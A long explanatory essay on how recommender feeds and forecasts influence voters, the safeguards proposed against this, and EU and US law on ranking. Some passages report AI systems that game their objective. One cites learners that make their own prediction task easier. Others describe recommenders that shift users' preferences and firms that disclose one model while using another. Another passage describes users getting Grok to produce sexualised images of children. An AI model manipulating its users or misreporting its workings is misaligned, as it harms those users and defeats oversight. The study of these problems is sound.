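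**Lack of consent.** People who read a forecast chose to read it. Users of both feeds accepted terms of service, but hardly anyone would call that agreement to a hidden political tilt. Consent to the engagement feed is weak where it is the default and the alternative is hard to find. Applied strictly, this test would condemn most political campaigning, since nobody agrees in advance to be persuaded by a canvasser or a billboard. Lack of consent matters most when people cannot easily refuse the influence.

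The forecaster passes the test of **partisan purpose** if she would have published the same number with the candidates reversed. The engagement feed also passes, even if it helps one side because that side's posts attract more replies. Only the owner fails, but a partisan purpose alone doesn't make his influence undue, because party newspapers and campaigns have one too. Purpose is also hard to prove from outside when ranking for engagement and favouring one side could produce the same feed.

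Anyone with polls and a website can publish a rival forecast, and critics can compare it with the result. But only the company can change its feed, and few outsiders can check what it did. *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) argues that intermediaries of this kind hold power over their users, shape the power users have over one another, and gradually change wider social structures. On this view, even an engagement feed with an innocent purpose needs justifying, because a company with that much control could start to bias it at any time. Performative power is most useful for assessing this concern because it measures what a firm is able to do.

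Users have some power in return. In a theorem that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe, a group makes up a share α of the data, and adds the same rare signal, such as an unusual tag, to examples that all carry the label it wants the model to predict. The model then gives that label to tagged items with a probability of at least

1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ

where ξ is how often the signal occurs in everyone else's data. If 1 percent of users take part and the tag occurs in one ordinary post in 10,000, the probability is at least 99 percent. But this assumes that the company trains on the data as they come, and a company that noticed the tag could discard those posts. Nor does the method make anyone accountable, since a covert campaign could use it as easily as a group of underpaid musicians.

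### Whether any ordering could be neutral

The best argument against all of these tests is that something has to come first, so no order is neutral. In the search experiment, whichever result was at the top drew the most clicks, so Google could not have arranged the page without influencing people. A chronological feed favours whoever posts most often, and a random one favours whoever posts most in total. Newspaper editors have always chosen what to put on the front page, often to help a party, and American law protects their choices. If no order is neutral, calling one influence "undue" may only mean that the speaker dislikes its result. A regulator who banned tilted feeds would also have to decide what an untilted feed looks like, which would impose the government's own tilt.

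A platform has to show posts in some order, and any order will influence people, but that doesn't make every order equally fair. A ballot must also list the candidates in some order, and the one listed first may gain a few votes. Officials can draw lots for the top place, and almost everyone would see the difference between that and always putting the governing party first. The difference is whether the choice depends on who benefits, and people can see it without comparing either ballot to one that has no influence.

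Performative power compares what users do now with what they would do if the company took another action open to it, so measuring it doesn't require a neutral baseline. An investigator can show that a change in ranking weights moved a million people's reading towards one party without claiming that the old weights were neutral. Whether the change was acceptable depends on the reasons for it and on who was able to object.

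Personalisation weakens the comparison with editors. An editor shows all readers the same front page, which rivals can buy and criticise, while a feed, as Peters points out, selects for each person separately, using records of her own behaviour. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, a firm has the most power when it can treat everyone differently. A reader can also change newspapers without losing touch with her friends, whereas leaving a platform may cut her off from them.

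Peters's other reply is that platforms have handed their editorial decisions to software, leaving no human judgment to protect. This is somewhat persuasive for the engagement feed, although people chose engagement as the goal and set the weights. It is hardly persuasive when an owner favours a party, because he is exercising the same kind of judgment as an editor. Under this argument, the most partisan feed would therefore get more protection than one that nobody meant to be political.

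A platform owner who disclosed the platform's political bias would have a stronger defence against the charge of undue influence. Users could allow for the bias, as readers do with a party newspaper, and those who stayed would have consented to it more fully. The concentration of power would still be a concern, but how much it matters depends on whether people have other platforms to use.

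## Safeguards in the design and testing of models

A company that wants to limit how far its feed steers people can change what the model learns to maximise, or measure the model's effects before and after release. Researchers have tried new ranking rules on thousands of real users. The evidence for penalising models that shift users' preferences, or for having a regulator run statistical tests on feeds, comes from proofs and simulations.

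### Learners that make their own task easier

A news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning readers' tastes, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learning programs improve their accuracy in the second way. In their simplest test, a program predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. The program can therefore reduce its error in the next round by making a larger error in this one.

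In one experiment, ordinary models, which adjust their predictions to reduce their current error, almost never made their next round of predictions easier. This changed when researchers trained many models side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Models that had made their next round easier scored well and were copied, so the behaviour spread, although the definition of error stayed the same. Companies that test several feeds and keep the best one make a similar selection.

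The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its actions. This mostly worked in the simple tests but worked poorly in a toy news recommender, where showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic and readers left if they disliked what they saw. Krueger and colleagues built this feedback into the simulation, so their results can't show how strong it is on a real platform.

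In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues proposed penalising recommender systems for shifting users' preferences. In their simulation, users' tastes drifted towards what they expected to see, and users with certain tastes were more predictable and so easier to satisfy. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement moved most of the users to one of those tastes.

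One safeguard starts with a second model, which learns from past records how users' tastes change and estimates how they would change under a new recommender. The designers compare the estimated tastes with the tastes users started with and those they would develop if recommendations were random. Suppose a woman now gets 8 points of enjoyment from the angry posts she chooses, but would have got only 2 with her original tastes. The difference of 6 is a warning sign. To penalise such differences, the recommender maximises the sum of enjoyment as judged by the user's current tastes and by each of the two baselines.

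| Score in the simulation | Short-term recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Judged by original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Judged by tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalised recommender gets 30 percent less engagement than the unpenalised long-term one, although Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight. It gets only about 8 percent less than the short-term recommender, so a company that had not yet begun to optimise for the long term would lose much less engagement by adopting the penalty.

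The figures in the table assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers used the learned model of users instead, the penalty still worked, but the model underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised recommender. Judged by users' original tastes, the recommender's true score was −0.08, but the model estimated it at 1.28. A company using this test before release might have approved a feed whose content its users would originally have disliked.

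A later proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), would keep the baseline but replace the penalty with two limits on how far a system may move a person's preferences, one for a single step and one for the total over a longer period. Both are relative to a reference system. Where nobody can observe preferences, the proposal compares the choices people would make in a fixed situation. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove in a model that users can themselves limit unwanted changes in their opinions by gradually consuming less recommended content. But users must first notice the influence, and few of Piccardi's participants did when researchers altered their feeds.

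### A statistical test for a regulator

Cen and Shah (2020), in *Regulating algorithmic filtering on social media*, designed a procedure that a regulator could use without knowing how users think. The platform and the regulator agree on which actions, such as following an account, adding a friend or liking a page, count as a user's consent to see something. They then use those actions to construct a baseline feed, the one the user would have had without the platform's filtering.

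The regulator then takes the baseline feed and the filtered feed and estimates what a reader would conclude from each, for example how favourably people talk about a candidate. This imaginary reader is the "most gullible user", a slightly misleading name for an ideal statistician who believes every post and draws the most precise conclusion that the posts allow. The regulator flags the filtered feed if

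distance between the two conclusions > threshold

The threshold is set so that two feeds drawn from the same source rarely trigger a false alarm, say 5 percent of the time. If the frequency of flags exceeds an agreed rate, the regulator investigates the platform.

Suppose that posts about a candidate typically differ from the average by one point on a favourability scale, and that filtering raises the average by 0.3 points. The test would flag the difference about 10 percent of the time with ten posts from each feed, and about 85 percent of the time with 200 from each. A platform with a tolerance of 20 percent would therefore pass with the smaller sample and fail with the larger one, even though the tilt is the same.

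In Cen and Shah's results, the cost to a platform of passing the regulator's test depends on whether the world changes. If it never changed, evidence would accumulate until the regulator could detect any difference between the platform's feeds and the baseline, and the platform could pass only by showing feeds statistically identical to the baseline. In a changing world, old posts are weaker evidence about the present, so the regulator always has to allow some difference. The cost can then be close to zero, provided that the platform's profit levels off or falls as its feed moves away from the baseline and the baseline is varied enough. That seems plausible for advertisements, because people want a mixture of new and familiar brands, but less plausible if a platform keeps earning more as its feed shows angrier posts.

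Cen and Shah also prove that, under similar conditions, the platform gains by showing more varied posts on a topic, because variety makes readers' conclusions less certain and gives the platform more freedom. Their proofs and simulations use a simple linear model of content. The test also measures how easily someone could tell two feeds apart rather than how far the feeds move a reader's opinions, and one shocking video might affect a reader more than fifty mild posts.

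### Who sets the baseline and the tolerance

In this procedure, the user's own choices provide the baseline, and outside experts set the false-alarm rate and the tolerance. Cen and Shah wanted neither the government nor the company to decide alone what people should see. But the company helps define consent, and its algorithm influences what users consent to.

In Gauthier's experiment on X, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed raised the share of conservative accounts' posts in people's chronological feeds from about 15 to 24 percent. If the share in the algorithmic feed were a fifth higher than that, it would be about 29 percent. A regulator who compared this feed with posts from the accounts people now follow would find a modest tilt, while one who used the original list of followed accounts would find that the share had nearly doubled. Using both lists would at least reveal this discrepancy,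 though the older list becomes less relevant as people's interests change.

It also matters which user actions count as consent. If replies do, a woman who argues with posts she hates would be treated as having asked for more of them. Carroll's alternative, random recommendations, avoids this problem but favours whoever posts most.

The tolerance is partly a political choice. If it were 5 percent instead of 20, the platform in the example would fail even with ten posts. But an untilted platform would also trigger flags 5 percent of the time by chance, so it would often exceed that tolerance. Somebody must also decide which topics to test, and one party may resent a regulator who tests posts about immigration but not posts about taxes.

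### Ranking by something other than engagement

Asking people what they want to see is the simplest alternative to predicting what they will click on. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about roughly twenty tweets each from their two feeds. They then built each person a new feed from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see. These feeds contained less anger and partisan content than the engagement-based feeds.

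The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing posts by the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own party fell, while hostility towards her opponents stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues then tried breaking ties between equally popular tweets by favouring those that were not hostile to the reader's opponents. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more posts from their own side, but the result was calculated from the same small set of tweets.

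*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Young adults' own rankings of news differed from the engagement-based ranking more than random rankings did, yet they contained about as much content from across the political divide. The two studies' results may differ because this one asked people to arrange a feed, while the other asked them to judge single tweets. People might reject an opponent's tweet when they see it alone but still want some variety overall.

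A feed based on stated preferences can also depend on the old algorithm's selection of posts. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reorders posts according to values that each user rates in a survey, but it takes those posts from the "For You" page. The engagement model therefore still determines which posts are available.

The table compares three alternatives. The second is one of the five algorithms Stray and colleagues tested, and the third comes from Guess and colleagues' experiment during the 2020 election.

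| Posts ranked by | Test | Effect | Cost to the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| What users say they want | Reordering of about 20 tweets per person | Less anger, but fewer posts from the other side | Unknown, because nobody used the feed |
| Predicted appeal to both parties | Field experiment lasting up to six months | No significant effect on polarization by itself | Less time spent on X |
| Time of posting | Three-month field experiment | No significant effect on attitudes, and more content from untrustworthy sources | Much less time spent on Facebook and Instagram |

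Platforms can also keep predicting engagement but change how much weight they give each type. X reportedly did this for replies, though its former head of product gave no data on the effect. The best field evidence is for demoting hostile posts, which slightly reduced polarization in Piccardi's experiment. Stray's experiment combined this with promoting constructive posts and also slightly reduced polarization. Neither experiment found a large fall in platform use, so a company would have difficulty arguing that it can't afford this safeguard.

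### Testing before and after release

A company can permanently withhold a new model from a random group of users, as Twitter did after 2016 by keeping some users on its chronological feed. Such a control group lets the company measure the model's long-term effect and provides training data that the model's predictions have not directly influenced. Fybish and Susnjak explain that without such data, retraining can teach a hospital's model that high-risk patients are safe, because staff acted on its earlier predictions and prevented those patients' readmissions.

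They also point out that a hospital would have to withhold model-recommended treatment from some patients, which is ethically difficult. Keeping people on a chronological feed seems much less serious than withholding treatment, but leaving a random group without protection from violent threats does not. Another method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, deliberately misclassifies some cases to find out whether a model is causing changes in its data. In moderation, that would mean deleting innocent posts or leaving harmful ones up.

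Even in a perfect control group on a social network, users read posts by people who have adapted to the algorithm, so the comparison misses part of the algorithm's effect. A publisher of election forecasts can't keep a control group once a forecast is in the news, but it can randomly vary whether visitors to its own site first see a probability or a vote share.

A company should also test what happens when it switches an algorithm on, since Gauthier's experiment found an effect on political opinions only when the algorithm was switched on, not when it was switched off. New users suit this test especially well because a company can assign them to a feed before they have followed anyone. The test also has to run long enough for users to adjust to the new ranking. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that this takes about three months, so a two-week trial may capture only users' first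 reaction.

Outsiders usually depend on companies for such experiments. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) object that platforms rarely disclose their own experiments and cooperate with only a few academics they select. They propose using open networks such as Bluesky, where independent researchers can build and alter the app, recommendation system or moderation service that participants use. This gives researchers much more control than a browser extension does, and they have already tested alternative feeds on open platforms during major political events. The results may not apply to Facebook or TikTok, though, because people who choose an open network probably differ from other users and may already be used to choosing their own feeds.

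Platforms and outside researchers cannot easily test how a whole public debate would change if everyone's feed changed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) describes a method for simulating this. The first stage of the model estimates which posts by politicians and news outlets each user sees, based on what similar users retweeted and how often each account posts. The second stage estimates whether the user retweets those posts, based on what the user retweeted the month before. Researchers can simulate a change to the feed by altering the first stage, or a change in users' behaviour by altering the second.

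They fitted the model to Italian Twitter data from 2018 to 2022. It described each month's retweets better than repeating the previous month's did, except in March 2020, when Covid-19 broke out in Italy. They then simulated a chronological feed and two measures aimed at users: reminders to think about accuracy, and "prebunking", or warning people about misinformation before they meet it. All three reduced retweeting. The chronological feed also spread users' attention over more accounts and made the audiences of different political groups overlap more. The measures aimed at users slightly narrowed attention and left that overlap unchanged.

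Pisani and colleagues also designed a change to the feed that improved attention and overlap while increasing retweets. Its benefits were only about a tenth as large as those of the chronological feed, which suggests that a platform can't get most of the benefit without losing some engagement.

The method is useful for choosing which changes to test, but it doesn't replace the tests. The researchers checked it against ordinary months, not against a real switch to a chronological feed. The model also takes the posts as given, so politicians can't change their tone, and it assumes that people retweet only accounts they retweeted the month before. This last assumption is a serious weakness, because a new feed may affect people mainly by introducing them to new accounts. The experiments on Facebook also showed that more overlap between audiences does not mean that opinions have changed.

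### Sorting models by strength and impact

Few models need every safeguard. Fybish and Susnjak offer a matrix for deciding how much attention a model deserves. They rate its performative effect as low, medium or high by how much using the model changes its later data. They rate its impact on the same scale by how serious the consequences of that change are. A hurricane forecast that saves thousands of lives rates low for impact because it does not alter the hurricane.

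The nine combinations lead to three kinds of treatment. If strength is low and impact is low or medium, ordinary monitoring is enough. If strength is medium or high but impact is low, as with a music recommender, the company can let automatic retraining handle the feedback. If impact is high, people should oversee the model and redesign it where necessary, regardless of strength.

FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast would probably have low strength, judging by the field experiments on turnout. In a safe state, the impact would also be low, and monitoring would be enough. But in a state as close as Michigan was that year, even a weak effect could help decide the presidency. Under the matrix, the forecast would then need human oversight, such as an editor who decides how to present the odds.

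X's "For You" feed has high strength, because it changes what people read, like and follow, and then learns from the results. Its impact is harder to rate, though the modest shift in opinions that Gauthier and colleagues measured might count as medium. Fybish and Susnjak's three categories do not include models with medium impact and medium or high strength. But their examples include a shopping recommender with medium ratings on both, for which they suggest algorithms that steer users towards a chosen goal, such as the users' long-term benefit. Using such algorithms for political news would let a company decide which opinions were good for people.

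Rating the feed's impact as high seems safer, since a small shift across millions of voters could change an election. The company could then no longer retrain the feed without human review, a drastic restriction for a feed that depends on fresh data. Fybish and Susnjak admit that the ratings are subjective, and a company that rates its own feed has a reason to choose "medium".

### Steering, gaming and deception

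Each of these safeguards also influences people. A strict penalty on changes from users' original tastes would favor a feed that keeps a woman's politics where they were when she joined at nineteen. Carroll and colleagues combine several baselines partly to avoid this. Krueger and colleagues would rather remove a model's incentive to change people than reward it for keeping them the same, because people also change their minds after hearing good arguments.

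Ranking by approval across parties has a different bias, towards ideas that both sides already accept, and could hold back a minority cause that most people will later support. A platform that announces this rule and applies it equally to both parties can defend it more easily than a hidden political tilt. But users who want to read angry politics could still reasonably complain if they couldn't turn the ranking off.

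Publishing a rule also makes it easier to get around. For example, Cen and Shah note that an article can comply with a limit on false statements and still mislead readers by leaving facts out. A platform could try to pass Cen and Shah's test by surrounding slanted posts with contradictory ones, since mixed evidence makes the slant harder to detect. The test limits this trick by also comparing how varied the two feeds are. Where a rule rewards approval from both parties, a campaign could exploit it by running fake accounts on both sides.

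Even a well-designed rule fails if the company does not follow it. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* analyses a firm that discloses one model and uses another. People respond to the disclosed model, θ_D, while the firm makes its decisions with θ_M. Its average loss is therefore

Risk(θ_M, D(θ_D))

A deceptive firm can always do at least as well as an honest one, and usually better, because only the honest firm has to use the same model in both places.

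One of the paper's examples is an airline that advertises one price on comparison sites and charges another when people book. If 300 − p people want a ticket at an advertised price of p dollars, an honest airline earns most by charging $150, which brings in 150 × $150 = $22,500. An airline that advertises $100 but charges $150 attracts 200 people and earns $30,000 if none of them leave on seeing the real price. Some would leave, and the paper considers firms that limit their deception because they fear losing customers or their reputation, but it concludes that these voluntary limits do not protect users enough.

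A social network could do the equivalent by publishing one set of ranking weights and using another. Published code doesn't rule this out, as Mick found with X's new rule for replies. A test like Cen and Shah's is less vulnerable to this deception because it examines the posts people received rather than the company's description of its model. The regulator would still need to collect those posts from users independently. Browser extensions can record them on a computer, but most people use social media on their phones.

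## Laws on ranking and moderation, and the public debate

The European Union requires the largest platforms to look for and reduce harm that their ranking and moderation systems might cause. By December 2026 these rules had led to several fines, including one on a social network, but to no final decision about how a feed ranks posts. American lawmakers have much less room to act, because the Supreme Court treats much ranking as constitutionally protected speech.

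### What the Digital Services Act requires

The strictest rules in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to services that at least a tenth of the EU's population visit each month (Peers, 2026), including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The European Commission enforces these rules itself.

Under Article 34, each company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year. These include actual or foreseeable harm to civic discourse and elections. The company must consider how its recommender and moderation systems add to each risk, and whether people could exploit those systems with fake accounts. Article 35 requires the company to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, which can include changing how it ranks content.

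The Commission doesn't have to establish whether a feed changed any votes, which nobody has been able to do. It can fine a company for a careless assessment or weak precautions, much as the regulator in Khan and Wright's negligence model fines a platform for making too little effort. This standard doesn't make clear how much effort is enough, but guidelines that the Commission issued in March 2024 give some detail for elections. They recommend, for example, that platforms give users real choices about their feeds and make posts less prominent once fact-checkers have found them false. A company may ignore the guidelines, but it may then have to show that its own measures work equally well.

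Article 38 requires each feed to have at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour. A chronological feed is one way to comply. TikTok offers a feed of videos that are popular locally and around the world. This breaks the feedback loop between one viewer and the model's predictions about her, but popular videos still gain views because they are already popular. Such a feed might even be easier for a network of fake accounts to exploit, because one burst of false likes could change what all its users see.

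The alternative feed need not be the default, and most people keep the default. Companies can also make the alternative inconvenient to use. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice of a non-profiled feed, after the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom complained that Meta's apps kept returning people to the algorithmic one. Gauthier's experiment on X suggested that even a lasting switch may not undo the algorithm's influence on long-standing users, because they still follow accounts it led them to.

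Article 40 lets researchers ask the company for data that are already public, such as posts and view counts, or apply through a national regulator for records that only the company holds. The second option became available in October 2025.

### Where the cases stand

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission opens proceedings, investigates, and may then send the company preliminary findings. The company can read the file and reply. If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine the company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). It can also accept commitments from the company and make them binding.

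The table combines the European Commission's *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*, which it updated on November 6, 2026, with its later announcements.

| Company | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| X | Paid checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine (December 5, 2025); action plan accepted in July 2026 |
| X | Risks from its recommender system | Open since December 2023; extended in January 2026 |
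| X | Risks from the chatbot Grok | Open since January 2026 |
| TikTok | Romanian elections | Open since December 17, 2024; no decision |
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding (February 6, 2026) |
| TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding (November 6, 2026) |
| Meta | Reporting of illegal content and appeals | Binding commitments (November 30, 2026) |
| Meta | Addictive design | Preliminary finding (July 10, 2026) |
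| Meta | Scam advertisements | Preliminary finding (December 3, 2026) |

The two larger fines on the Commission's list went to shopping sites, €550 million to AliExpress and €200 million to Temu.

**X.** The EU fined X on three grounds. Its paid blue checkmark deceived users and exposed them to impersonators, according to Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026). Its archive of advertisements was unreliable and hard to search, and X obstructed researchers who wanted public data. X has since agreed to give eligible researchers free access to this data and to stop forbidding them to collect public posts automatically. A board of national regulators judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to audit it. The European Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points, and gave X six months to carry it out, according to *Commission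 accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). In January 2027, more than three years after the case began, researchers may therefore get the access the law entitles them to.

The part of the case most relevant to elections is less advanced. The European Commission began examining the risks of X's recommender in December 2023 and widened the inquiry in January 2026, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It has published no findings on those risks.

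**TikTok.** The European Commission's preliminary finding against TikTok in November concerns a feedback loop. The Commission objects that the more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more the feed recommends similar ones, even when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026) reports that officials called this the first direct challenge by EU regulators to a large platform's engagement-based ranking. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

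The finding concerns mental health, but a feed that learns from engagement ranks political videos in much the same way. If the European Commission confirms its view and makes TikTok change its ranking, it will find it easier to demand similar changes where the risk is to elections. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, the Commission already says that TikTok needs to change the basic design of its service, for instance by phasing out infinite scroll and adapting its recommender.

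The Romanian case directly tests the election rules. The Commission suspects that TikTok broke Articles 34 and 35, and it drew on declassified intelligence and TikTok's own risk reports when it opened the case, according to The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024). The Commission promised to give the case priority. Romania held its repeat election in May 2025, and the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence in October 2026, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

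Meta's commitments of November 30 cover how users report illegal content and contest moderation decisions. Reporting a post now takes 11 to 20 clicks and will take two, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Users who appeal a removal or demotion will be able to explain themselves and attach files. Meta has four months to make the changes.

Easier reporting could affect the moderation loop as well as users' convenience, since classifiers learn partly from posts that users report. In the earlier invented example, a platform that raised its threshold left up 550 violations, and users reported 110 of them. If easier reporting doubled that number, reviewers would label another 110 posts that the classifier had missed. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, calls the improvements superficial and points to a problem the commitments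 don't address, which is that Meta suspends accounts without good reason.

When the Commission opened its case against Meta in April 2024, it also questioned Meta's policy of demoting political content in its feeds. Meta has since abandoned that policy in general. Neither the November commitments nor the December finding settles whether the policy was lawful.

### Political advertising

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied in full since October 10, 2025. Every political advertisement must carry a label that shows who paid for it, which election it concerns and whether the advertiser targeted it. Online, advertisers and platforms may use personal data to choose who sees a political advertisement only if the person gave them the data and explicitly agreed to this use. They may not build profiles from sensitive data such as religion, ethnicity or political opinions.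 In the three months before an election, sponsors from outside the EU may not pay for political advertisements.

The consent rule also covers the software that decides which members of a target audience see an advertisement. If it covered only the buyer's choices, it would not apply to the sorting by party that Ali and colleagues found in Facebook's delivery software.

EU lawmakers wanted to make political advertisements transparent, but their rules mostly drove the advertisements off the biggest platforms. Google responded in November 2024 by announcing that it would stop carrying political advertising in the EU, and Meta followed in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. TikTok had banned political advertising years earlier.

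The loss of political advertisements probably changes few votes, judging by Allcott's experiment during the 2020 US election, but both presidential candidates that year were already famous. A new, unknown party may be hurt more, and it now depends for its audience on the ranked feed, which favours posts that get a reaction. The regulation also covers undisclosed payments to influencers, such as those in the Romanian campaign, but a platform does not prevent these payments when it stops selling political advertisements. The withdrawal may therefore have removed the advertisements that were easiest to trace.

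### The American constitution and the feed

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing conservative views. The Texas law barred them from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint expressed. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws, and the Supreme Court ruled on them in *Moody v. NetChoice* on July 1, 2024.

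The court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover, from feeds to private messages. But Justice Elena Kagan also wrote for the majority that when a company chooses and ranks posts by its own standards, as Facebook does in its feed, it is making an expressive product, like a newspaper editor. Under the First Amendment, she wrote, the government may not interfere with that product just to achieve a better balance of views.

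In a footnote, the majority said it was not addressing feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online". Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that an algorithm that only shows people what it predicts they will like might not express anything on the company's behalf. Three other justices considered the whole discussion of feeds unnecessary to the decision and therefore not binding.

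Probably no large feed responds solely to users' behaviour. X ranks posts mostly by predicted reactions, but its employees chose the weights, and the company filters out posts that break its rules. A court could find the whole feed expressive because of the filters, or it could consider the prediction of replies separately and find that part not expressive.

Lower courts have since disagreed about whether platforms can be held liable for what they recommend. In August 2024 a federal appeals court in Philadelphia let a mother sue TikTok over her daughter's death. TikTok's feed had recommended videos of a choking "challenge" to the girl, who died attempting it. US law protects platforms from most liability for what users post, but the court reasoned that this protection doesn't cover recommendations if they are the company's own speech. Under this reasoning, a platform whose ranking is constitutionally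 protected as speech may also be liable for it. In February 2025 another appeals court rejected a similar claim against Facebook.

California has gone furthest in regulating the feed itself. A 2024 law forbids platforms to give minors an "addictive feed", roughly one that recommends posts based on data about the user, unless a parent agrees. In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of the law stand, in part because NetChoice hadn't established the facts needed to decide whether a given algorithm is expressive. New York has passed a similar law. Both laws make a feed without such recommendations the default, which Article 38 doesn't do, but they apply only to minors, who are mostly too young to vote.

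American courts can block even a law that only requires platforms to report on their moderation. California had required platforms to tell the state how they define and moderate hate speech, extremism and disinformation. An appeals court found in September 2024 that this requirement probably amounted to forced speech on controversial subjects, and the state later agreed not to enforce it. A company could raise the same objection to an American law requiring risk assessments like those in the EU's Digital Services Act.

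### What people say they want

In 2026, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46 percent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 percent algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest social media users, 44 percent preferred algorithmic feeds and 38 percent chronological ones.

People who like algorithmic feeds may spend more time on them, or long use may have made the heaviest users accustomed to the feeds and fond of them. In the second case, their preference is partly a product of the feed. A single survey can't separate these explanations, and a company that cited its heaviest users as proof of satisfaction would be ignoring the second.

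People may also answer differently when they judge posts rather than types of feed, since Milli's participants slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets. In a survey, people may favor a "chronological" feed because it sounds fair, or because they think of friends' posts they have missed rather than accounts that post constantly.

Opinion about political advertising is less divided. In a September 2020 Pew Research Center survey of about 10,000 US adults, 54 percent thought social media companies should allow no political advertisements, and 77 percent found it unacceptable for the companies to use data about people's online activity to show them advertisements from campaigns. Google and Meta have since largely stopped carrying political advertisements in the European Union. Neither survey included a question about government regulation, and people who dislike a feed may not want a regulator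 to change it.

### Whether binding duties work

Supporters of binding duties argue that companies won't give up engagement unless they have to, and will drop voluntary safeguards when the political mood changes. Their best example is Meta's decision to end fact-checking in the United States. The DSA may well be why Meta has hesitated to do the same in Europe, though it could have other reasons.

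*The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) regards the fine on X as a victory that the EU is afraid to claim. The fine led X to promise researchers access to data they had sought for years. Meta's reporting tools are another concrete gain. These changes affect archives, forms and access, but the feeds still rank posts by predicted engagement.

The law has worked fastest against a feature that a company could switch off. On April 22, 2024, the European Commission threatened emergency measures against TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and by April 24 TikTok had suspended the rewards. A ranking model can't be switched off in the same way, so the Commission has to argue about which of many weights and predictions causes the harm, what a safer feed would look like and how anyone would check, while the company keeps changing the model.

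*Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, published before the first fine, attributes slow enforcement to the law's complexity as well as the EU's trade talks with Washington and the war in Ukraine. Ex and colleagues found that existing measures against election interference are only partly effective. Experts they consulted said platforms seem to neglect even simple steps, such as removing fake accounts.

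Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users got Grok to produce at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. Nobody defends such images as political speech, so if regulators can't act effectively against them, she sees little hope for more contested kinds of content, which include election posts.

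### The charge of censorship

Critics fear that a government that can punish "risks to civic discourse" will end up deciding what people may say. In Romania, the nationalist party AUR accuses the Commission of helping to censor campaign messages during the 2024 election, according to Mediafax's *AUR acuză Comisia Europeană de implicare în cenzurarea mesajelor electorale din România* (2026). The US government makes a similar but broader charge. Weeks after the fine on X, the State Department banned Thierry Breton from entering the country. Breton is a former commissioner who had championed the DSA.

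The record so far gives this charge limited support. The fine on X concerned deceptive design and withheld data, not opinions. The Commission also questioned Meta's demotion of political content, a policy that made political speech harder to find. There is more reason to worry about what companies do to avoid a case. A platform can be fined up to 6 percent of its turnover for underestimating a risk but usually faces no penalty for demoting a harmless post, so it has a reason to demote too much. Outsiders would struggle to detect this, because a demoted post stays online and its author may never find out.

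The Commission has made itself harder to defend by working in secret. Fabbri's *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (2026) explains that the Commission treats the evidence it collects as confidential by default. The public first read the decision against X in January 2026, when a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives released it. The Commission did not publish the 181-page decision itself until May, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published* (2026).

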